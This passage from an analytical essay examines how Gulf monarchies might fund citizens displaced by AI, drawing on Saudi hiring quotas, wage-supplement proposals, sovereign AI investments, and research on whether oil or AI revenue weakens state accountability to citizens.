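The pandemic showed how quickly Gulf monarchies can support citizens' wages. In April 2020, Saudi Arabia said it would pay 60% of the wages of citizens in affected private companies for three months, up to a limit. Bahrain paid the full wages of about 100,000 citizens in private jobs, also for three months. Both governments expected the jobs to return. They used money from their unemployment insurance systems, neither of which has enough to pay that many people indefinitely.

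### What Nitaqat achieved

Quotas are attractive to a government with a deficit because employers pay for them. The best evidence on what they cost comes from *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck 2017), which studied the first 16 months of Nitaqat using government records on all private companies in Saudi Arabia.

In 2011 about 60% of employed Saudis worked in the public sector, and foreigners made up 90% of workers in private companies outside oil. Official unemployment among people aged 20 to 25 was 40%. Cortés writes in *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force* that the government felt threatened by the social and political consequences. The Nitaqat program set quotas for Saudi employees based on a company's industry and size. It applied to companies with more than ten employees, and the government automatically checked their staff against social security and visa records.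 Earlier quotas had been more ambitious on paper, but officials had mostly not enforced them.

Peck compared companies just below their quota, which suddenly had a strong reason to hire Saudis, with similar companies just above it, which did not. To estimate the program's total effect, Peck also compared changes over time in different groups of companies, which gives only approximate totals.

| Effect over 16 months | Peck's estimate |
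|---|---|
| Saudi jobs added in existing companies | 63,000 |
| Saudi jobs added in new companies | 30,000 |
| Companies that closed because of the program | 11,000 |
| Share of companies closing | Up from 19% to 28% |
| Fall in total employment at surviving companies | 948,000 |

For every Saudi job the quotas added in existing companies, total employment at the companies that survived was about 15 jobs lower than it would have been without the quotas. Saudi employment rose, so the missing jobs must have been ones foreigners lost or were never hired for. Most of the companies that closed had started with no Saudi employees, as had nearly three-quarters of all companies. Some of those that closed would have had to pay for separate workspaces and entrances before they could hire women.

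Not all the new jobs were useful. Peck cites a survey in which managers worried that companies were hiring Saudis only to meet the quota. Such a job resembles an unneeded government job, except that the company pays for it. AI would probably create more of these jobs by leaving companies with citizens on staff whose work they no longer need.

Saudi Arabia's record on private jobs looks better over the longer term. Only about 600,000 Saudis worked in private companies outside oil in 2011. By the second quarter of 2026, a record 2.65 million had private jobs, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة*. The two counts may not cover the same companies, but that wouldn't explain such a large increase. Besides imposing quotas, Saudi Arabia made it much easier for women to work and raised the cost of employing foreigners, which also contributed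 to the increase.

Unemployment among Saudis was 6.5% in the same quarter, close to the record low of 6.3% in early 2025. The government had already met its 2030 target of 7% and now aims for 5% by the end of the decade (Narayanan, 2026, *Saudi Arabia unemployment falls to 3% as labor market expands*). Saudi companies added 56,500 citizens in three months despite a war in the region.

These figures do not show that AI has yet caused large job losses among Saudis. But only 48.7% of Saudis aged 15 and over were working or looking for work, and the unemployment rate would not count any graduates who had stopped looking because of AI.

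### Hertog's alternative to the job guarantee

Hertog proposes that the state stop using surplus government jobs to distribute wealth and instead top up the incomes of citizens in low-paid private work. The Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States and a wage supplement in Singapore work in a similar way. Because the payment goes only to people with jobs, it rewards work. It would also help citizens compete with migrants, who accept wages too low to give a Gulf citizen a middle-class life.

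Bahrain shows why this might appeal to a government short of money. Its government spent 1.4 billion dinars ($3.7 billion) on wages in 2021, nearly 40% of its total spending. More than half of that went to the security services, which employ almost only Sunni citizens, though many Bahrainis are Shia. Over a third of Bahrainis in private-sector jobs earned less than 350 dinars ($930) a month in 2022.

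Hertog estimates that cutting Bahrain's public payroll by 10%, mainly through voluntary departures, would save about 140 million dinars a year. Divided among the roughly 100,000 Bahrainis in private jobs, this comes to 1,400 dinars each a year. If only those earning less than 600 dinars a month qualified, they would get an average of 2,200 dinars a year. The government could then give someone who earns 300 dinars a month another 200, and give smaller amounts to people with higher wages. Cutting household electricity subsidies would save about as much as cutting the payroll.

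Hertog acknowledges that employers would capture some of the benefit, because workers who receive a supplement will accept lower wages. Strategy&'s *Redefining the social contract*, which Hertog co-wrote, also recommends permanent supplements and argues that the temporary grants some Gulf states have tried are not enough to preserve the old promise of a middle-class life.

Hertog's 2023 proposal for a wage supplement addresses low wages, not a shortage of jobs. Only citizens with jobs would receive it, so those who lost their work to AI would get nothing. The spread of AI would also make its funding less secure. Hertog suggests higher fees on foreign workers, but this income would fall if software replaced them. Cutting the public payroll to fund the supplement would send more citizens into the private labor market just as companies needed fewer clerks.

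A government could remove the work requirement and pay every citizen a basic income. This would protect people without jobs, but it would cost much more, and citizens with good government jobs would receive it too. In Saudi Arabia, paying about 13 million adults $500 a month each would cost $78 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of government revenue. The state could afford that only by cutting existing salaries and subsidies, and the recipients would object.

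### What it would cost to put displaced citizens on the payroll

Suppose AI eliminated the jobs of one in ten citizens who work for private employers, and the government gave them all public jobs at average pay. The table shows the estimated yearly cost in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The average pay comes from Hertog's article, and the number of Kuwaitis is estimated from about 450,000 working citizens, 16% of whom work outside government.

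| | Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens in private jobs | 2.65 million | About 70,000 |
| One in ten of them | 265,000 | 7,000 |
| Average monthly government pay for citizens | 11,668 riyals (2020) | 1,481 dinars (2015) |
| Yearly cost | 37 billion riyals ($9.9 billion) | 124 million dinars ($400 million) |
| Share of government revenue | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Share of revenue if all of them lost their jobs | 31% | 7% |

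The Saudi calculation uses expected revenue for 2026, and the Kuwaiti one uses the prewar budget for 2025–26. The pay figures are old, so the true cost is probably higher, especially in Kuwait. The figures also leave out pensions and office space, but new recruits earn less than the average employee, which would lower the cost.

Saudi Arabia could manage the first year. The extra cost would increase its expected 2026 deficit by about 15%. But the government would have to pay these people until they retired, and if AI eliminated another tenth of private-sector jobs every few years, the wage bill would soon become unaffordable.

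The cost is low in Kuwait mainly because so few Kuwaitis have private jobs to lose. The state already employs most other Kuwaiti workers, so it has been paying for this protection for decades. The next generation is a harder problem. If private companies stop hiring young Kuwaitis, the state will have to employ nearly all of them, and its wage bill was already close to its oil revenue in a normal year.

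Paying people without employing them would cost less than giving them government jobs. The average Saudi in a private job earned 8,031 riyals a month in 2020. Replacing half of that income for the same 265,000 people would cost about 13 billion riyals a year, roughly a third of the cost of government jobs. Many of them would still consider it a much worse offer. By Hertog's figures, average government pay is about 45% higher than private pay, and a government job also brings security and standing.

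### Using AI in the government offices that employ citizens

The Gulf monarchies are introducing AI in the government offices where they have given citizens jobs. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. It wants to automate all government processes and introduce more than 200 AI systems. That April, the UAE's federal government said it would use AI to help draft and revise laws.

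Saudi Arabia set up a national authority for data and AI in 2019. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Prepares for the AI Age by Building National Talent* (2026) describes a strategy of building computing infrastructure while training citizens to use AI. Training helps a government that doesn't want to choose between its employees and the technology, because it can present AI as a skill for citizens to learn rather than a replacement for them.

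The effect on staff is unclear. Abu Dhabi predicted that its plan would create more than 5,000 jobs, although it intends to automate every process. Neither government appears to have published figures on how many positions AI has made unnecessary, or announced that it would dismiss citizens because of AI. Without such figures, the absence of announced layoffs is weak evidence of how much work employees still have.

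Hertog writes that Gulf governments already employ far more people than they need. If AI does a clerk's work and the clerk stays, the state pays for both. It saves money only if it employs fewer people, which would break its promise. Higher productivity, the usual reason for a company to buy the software, mostly makes the surplus of staff more obvious in an office that exists partly to provide incomes.

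Governments could get around this by replacing foreigners first. This would work best in Qatar, where many public employees are foreign, and hardly at all in agencies that employ only citizens. They could also keep their current employees and hire fewer new ones. If 3% of employees retired each year and the state replaced none of them, its workforce would shrink by about a quarter in ten years without dismissals. The lost jobs would all be ones that young citizens might otherwise have gotten. In the states under more strain, that would enlarge the group of outsiders Hertog describes.

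AI could still strengthen the bargain by improving public services. Citizens also expect good healthcare, good schools and prompt permits, and a state that provides them more efficiently may gain support. Al Hussein and Alhussein stress that Gulf citizens care about their privileges and national identity as well as money. Emiratis, for example, complained when the government offered citizenship to some foreigners. For people who think this way, faster services may not make up for losing a secure position that sets citizens apart.

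### Could AI investments replace oil income?

The Gulf monarchies may be able to use profits from AI to compensate citizens who lose their jobs to it. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, reports that they are drawing on more than $5 trillion in sovereign wealth to build computing capacity, and that governments lead most of the work. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. In Abu Dhabi, the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX, which has invested in OpenAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has a stake in Anthropic.

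These investments would be a sensible hedge. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, the Gulf funds would receive a share of those profits as owners, without the difficulty of taxing them.

It is uncertain how much Gulf governments would receive from their AI investments. Their funds publish little about what they earn from AI, and Toukan calls the political economy of many of these investments opaque. Much of the gain on AI company shares so far has come from rising valuations, which a government can't use to pay salaries until it sells some shares. Competition could also keep AI prices low, in which case most of the benefit would go to businesses that use AI rather than those that sell it.

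If each country put a tenth of its fund into AI and earned 8% a year, the income would be about $12,000 per citizen in Qatar and $5,000 in Kuwait, but less than $400 in Saudi Arabia and $200 or less in Oman and Bahrain. Kuwait would earn about 20 times the cost of its public jobs in the example above. Saudi Arabia would earn about $7.3 billion, less than the $9.9 billion its public jobs would cost. AI income on this scale would therefore most help the states that already find it easiest to keep their promise of jobs and income.

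Data centers in the Gulf could bring in money from abroad by selling computing power, and the region has plenty of cheap energy and capital for them. Like oil, they could do this without employing many citizens. Building one takes thousands of workers, but in the Gulf most of them would be migrants, and running even a very large one usually takes hundreds. If each one employed 500 people, all of them Saudi, Saudi Arabia would need 530 data centers to employ the 265,000 people in the example.

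Computing is also a less dependable source of rent than oil. An oil field can produce for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years and owners have to replace them. The most advanced chips come from American companies, and the US government decides who may import them. Toukan notes that the Trump administration relaxed its restrictions for the Gulf, but a later administration could tighten them.

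The war added a more immediate problem, because a data center in Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles. Shares in an American AI company would be a safer way to save for when the oil stops flowing, but they would provide even fewer jobs at home. The IMF has also advised Saudi Arabia's fund, the PIF, to be more selective about its investments and leave more to private investors, which could mean fewer of the domestic projects that the government has been counting on to employ young Saudis.

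## Would revenue from AI make every state a rentier state?

The Gulf monarchies get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Several writers on AI expect other states to come to depend on AI income in the same way, and think this would leave most people worse off. They base this on a theory about why governments treat people well, and much of the evidence for that theory comes from oil states.

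### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. States educate, protect and listen to people largely because they need their labor, their taxes and their service as soldiers and officials.
2. AI will do the work, generate the revenue, and run much of the army and the bureaucracy.
3. States will therefore no longer need most people.
4. Unless something else forces them to continue, they will stop investing in people and listening to them.

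*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to companies as well as states. It argues that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organizations' power by voting or rebelling. For example, parents may always want human teachers, but a state has less reason to fund schools if graduates will never earn taxable income.

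The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to harm growth, institutions or democracy. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger because oil states still need people to run the government and the army, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state in line with their interests. One is deliberate, such as voting. The other is unintended and comes from the state's need for people's cooperation, which limits how badly it can mistreat them. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI made this cooperation unnecessary, elections might continue while governments had less and less to lose by ignoring the result. Nobody would have to plan this, because each ministry and company would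 adopt the systems that worked best, and companies that profited could use the money to influence the rules.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, and a severe one, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The mild outcome resembles the position of many Gulf citizens today.

The political version of the argument concerns democracies. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, which suggests that elites shared power when they needed mass armies and educated workers, and when growing equality reduced what they stood to lose from redistribution. Von Knebel concludes that the automation of labor and rising inequality are the greatest threats AI poses to democracies, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. Autocracies that provide for their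 citizens, as in the Gulf, might be the most stable regimes. But modern democracy is young, and von Knebel acknowledges that the small number of cases makes it hard to generalize.

### What oil has done to democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The study compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier, controlling for income, religion and the state's previous score. A state as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

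The effect was much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports of $10 billion a year would reduce the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also examined whether taxes explained the result. States that relied more on taxing income, profits and goods were more democratic, but taking this into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. However, the measure combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would count as a heavy taxer, like most democracies, rather than a light one, like Kuwait. The test therefore can't show whether replacing taxes on workers with taxes on AI companies would harm democracy.

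Michael Herb's study of taxation and representation, whose abstract appears in *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?* (2005), disputes the overall finding. Oil makes countries richer, and richer countries are more often democratic. Without oil, Saudi Arabia might have been as poor as Yemen, and few people would have expected it to be a democracy. Herb allowed for this by estimating what each country's income would have been without its resources, according to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, an early draft by Haber and Menaldo (2007). In data covering several regions, he found no consistent evidence that relying on rents made a country less likely to be democratic overall.

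Oil states may differ from other states in ways that researchers can't measure, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore looked at changes within countries between 1800 and 2006. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

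Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil's effects. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Many oil states had also become somewhat more democratic, so comparing each one only with its own past had made oil look harmless.

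Andersen and Ross think the change came from the wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they can't prove this explanation, but Lall (2017), using a different way of handling missing data, also found that oil was linked to less democracy only after the nationalizations. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) provides further support from countries whose oil was running out.

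Oil income's effect on democracy isn't large, even in the studies that find one. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on where they placed the break in the data. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explained about 3% of the variation in their scores over time.

Some of the apparent effect may also come from survivorship bias, according to research on the Arabian Peninsula described in PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse*. If oil helped some small monarchies stay independent while neighbors without oil were absorbed by larger countries, oil-rich autocracies will be overrepresented among today's states. The pattern also varies by region. Research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average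 been more democratic than their neighbors.

The most consistent finding is that oil helps existing autocracies last. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, calls the evidence for this robust. Andersen and Ross point to studies that find no average effect on countries that are already democracies. If AI revenue worked the same way, it would do more to keep the rulers of China and the Gulf in power than to endanger elections in Sweden.

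However, these studies can only test the part of the argument about revenue. Oil gave governments another source of money, but no oil-rich democracy has ever stopped needing most of its workers, so nobody has observed what a democracy does when that happens.

### Do states look after only the people they need?

The theory predicts that people in oil states will be poor because their rulers don't need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) says that this has happened in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". That is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens in government jobs earned an average of more than $3,000 a month in 2020, and citizens of both countries receive free public healthcare and education. Poverty did become widespread in Venezuela, but only after an economic collapse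 in the 2010s. Venezuela had the same oil when it was among the richest countries in Latin America.

The Gulf is close to the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its economies depend on foreign workers, who get the least from the state, while many of the citizens the state provides for do work that the economy could do without. Citizens have a strong claim on Gulf rulers because they belong to the group whose loyalty the rulers want, while foreign workers don't have much of a claim despite being useful.

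Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person and autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle controlled the oil money.

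Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, so he had an urgent reason to win people over. This supports the idea that rulers respond to pressure, but it also shows that people can put pressure on a state even when it doesn't need their labor.

Drago and Laine's other main example, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker. They ask how a country with $24 trillion of untapped minerals can be so poor. But minerals still in the ground don't provide a government with any income, so they can't have made it independent of its people. Decades of war and misrule better explain the country's poverty.

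Democracies also spend heavily on people who no longer work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support retired Americans, take up more than a third of the US federal budget. Retired people pay less tax than workers and don't serve in the army, but they vote in large numbers. However, their position may not be a reliable guide to an economy without work. Most of them paid into the system for decades, and younger workers support it partly because they expect to retire too. Many voters would think that people who had never had a job had a weaker claim to support.

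The argument also depends on a contested historical link between taxes and representation. Boucoyannis (2015) disputes that rulers granted representation because they needed taxes. Morrison, in *Nontaxation and Representation*, argues that taxation makes governments unstable rather than representative, and that income from oil or foreign aid makes them more stable. If Morrison is right, AI revenue might stabilize a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

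This shows that governments have reasons to treat people well besides needing them, such as elections and fear of revolt, though it doesn't show that they would treat people well if they didn't need them. The argument therefore depends on whether AI would remove those other reasons too.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the best evidence that a state can receive a fortune from oil and remain accountable. Oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, and its sovereign wealth fund owns more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and critical media. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic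 did not.

Norway has large oil revenues, but most adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes. The government saves most of the oil money in a fund that invests abroad, and it aims to spend only about the fund's expected return each year. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can survive a large income from rent, but it doesn't show whether they could survive the end of employment.

Alaska gives people money more directly. It was already a US state with an elected legislature when companies found a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings.

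The dividend has proved less secure than the fund. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, cutting it to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protected the fund's principal but did not guarantee anyone a payment, so legislators had to approve the dividend each year like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising much larger dividends, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would require. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought about three times as much.

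Voters could still punish politicians who cut the dividend, and the state had other reasons to cut it, such as paying for schools. But even in a democracy with strong courts, a popular payment lost most of its value. A dividend this small is a bonus for most families, but a similar cut would be far more serious for people with no other income.

### Is provision without political power secure?

Gulf rulers have provided for their citizens for half a century, through several falls in oil prices. In 2011 they responded to the threat of unrest with more money and jobs, although Bahrain also used force. But citizens had little say in this generosity and would have few ways to defend it if their rulers changed their minds.

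Kuwait's elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Around the same time, the government began revoking citizenship on a large scale. By May 2025 more than 37,000 people had lost it, most of them women who had become citizens through marriage. Officials said these women could keep their social benefits, and they may well do so, but only because the government chose to allow it.

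Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt can protect people for long. A ruler who buys off protesters can return to repression later, which is the commitment problem again. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts much easier to detect and defeat. On the other hand, Von Knebel mentions that rebels might also get autonomous weapons.

AI surveillance raises false alarms when it is used for mass prediction, but even imperfect surveillance could make organizing a revolt more dangerous. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would probably matter more. Iran's rulers survived the protests of January 2026 because enough armed people were willing to shoot. A ruler with obedient machines would not need such people, although whoever controlled the machines might be able to remove the ruler.

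### How AI differs from oil

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Most states are a long way from depending on AI for it. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If other revenue stayed the same, revenue from companies would have to more than triple to reach 30% of the total, the share that Norway gets from oil. Even if other revenue fell by half, revenue from companies would have to grow more than elevenfold to reach 75%, the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

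**AI profits may go to foreign companies.** An oil field can't leave the country, and governments could take it over, as many did in the 1970s. AI companies can be based anywhere. Suppose a firm employs workers who earn 100 and pay 30 in tax, then replaces them with AI that it rents from abroad for 20. If the firm keeps the other 80 as profit and pays 20% tax on it, the state collects 16 instead of 30. The state could nationalize a local data center, but the foreign company could then stop supplying new models.

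Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil while foreign companies kept much of the profit. Many countries would be in a similar position with AI, which weakens the claim that every state would become a rentier state. But their governments would also have less money to compensate people who lose their jobs. The countries most likely to collect large rents are those that own the leading AI companies or control the supply of chips.

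**Competition can reduce AI profits.** Oil stays profitable partly because low-cost oil fields are scarce and exporters agree to limit production. If competition kept AI prices low, no government would have a large AI rent to fund itself with.

This also weakens the comparison with oil, though perhaps not everywhere. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, chips and data centers to remain valuable, so the rent might move to their owners. A government that controlled those assets could still become a rentier state, even if the companies selling AI made little profit.

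**Businesses that use AI still need customers.** Gulf states sell their oil to foreigners and can prosper even if their own citizens buy little. Most businesses that use AI sell to people, directly or indirectly, and Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the US economy. If wages collapsed around the world, many companies would lose their market, so for a while businesses have a common interest in people having money.

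But the need for customers gives each company little reason to fund their spending itself. Suppose a government taxes companies 100 and gives the money to people who spend it all on those companies' products. If the products cost 60 to make, the companies recover only 40, leaving them 60 worse off than without the tax. Drago and Laine also argue that companies could increasingly sell to one another, to governments and to wealthy owners. The need for customers therefore weakens the rentier-state argument most during the transition, and less if an economy can eventually grow without ordinary consumers.

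**AI can replace people inside the state.** Oil money pays soldiers, police and officials, but AI might do their work. This difference strengthens the argument most. Officials who refuse an order and soldiers who won't fire on a crowd have limited what rulers can do in every kind of regime, including oil monarchies. Oil states provide no evidence of what happens without such people.

### Taxing AI early

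Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about citizens. If the theory is right, the timing makes sense, because citizens have more influence while the economy still depends on them.

The fiscal case for acting early doesn't require the theory to be right. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of the economy:

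(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Workers receive about 60% of income in the United States. At that share, if ε is 1, a government could raise at most 37.5% of GDP by taxing labor. If workers' share fell to 20%, the maximum would fall to about 17%.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models similar to the one in Representative Casar's bill in the US Congress. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check how many tokens each AI company had sold and report the tax due. If direct checks failed, they would estimate usage from an average or inspect the system more closely. Governments would collect the tax where people used the AI, so a country without AI companies would still receive revenue. This addresses the problem of foreign profits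 better than an ordinary profit tax, which companies can avoid by moving their patents and software to low-tax countries.

The proposal has a serious gap because the tax could miss much of the AI use that displaces workers. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and would exempt, for example, a chatbot sold to another business. A company that rents AI to replace its clerks is also a business customer, so its purchase could be exempt too, while someone who pays for a chatbot at home would be taxed. Companies that run models on their own computers would also be difficult to tax, which Irwin and colleagues recognize as an unsolved problem.

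A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would be closer to a rentier state, and might protect those companies from rules that reduced their profits. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state gains power over people who depend on it for their income. Drago and Laine expect competition between countries to discourage high taxes, since a state that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind one that did not.

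A state may be able to avoid becoming a rentier state if it keeps taxing other things and limits what leaders can do with AI revenue. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2019) found that resource rents reduce governments' incentive to build a broad tax system, but that limits on executive power may reduce or cancel this effect. For AI, that would mean setting up the tax while parliaments and courts can still control how the government spends the revenue.

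### Shared ownership and a right to income

Instead of taxing AI profits, a government could own part of the companies that earn them, as some Gulf funds already do. Countries with no AI industry can do this too by buying shares abroad. But they need savings first, and they must buy at prices that already reflect the profits investors expect. A poor country that waited until AI had reduced its tax revenue would have little to invest.

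It matters whether the state or individual citizens own the shares. A state fund is easier to manage and can spread its risks, but leaders who control it gain the same independence from taxpayers that oil gives a Gulf monarch. Shares held by citizens would leave less money under the government's control and, like redistributed land, would be hard to take back.

Individual ownership can fail too. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and managers and wealthy investors gained control of much of the economy. A program that gave people AI shares could forbid them to sell the shares, so that they received only the dividends. The shares would then work more like Alaska's dividend, except that each person would have a legal claim to the income.

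Relying on AI companies to share their profits voluntarily would be riskier. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits and planned for the rest to benefit humanity, but Drago and Laine point out that it later moved to remove the caps.

A constitutional right to income would go further than a dividend, because courts could order a government to pay. Its strength would depend on the wording. Alaska's constitution protects the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid from it. South Africa's gives everyone a right of access to social security, but requires the state to provide it only "within its available resources". A government whose tax revenue had collapsed could cite such a limit to justify paying very little. A right to a fixed share of AI revenue would be easier to enforce than a right to a fixed amount, though it would not guarantee anyone enough to live on.

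A constitutional right also depends on courts that can rule against the government and officials who will carry out the ruling. Norway and Alaska had such courts and officials before they had oil. Kuwait's constitution didn't stop the emir from suspending parts of it.
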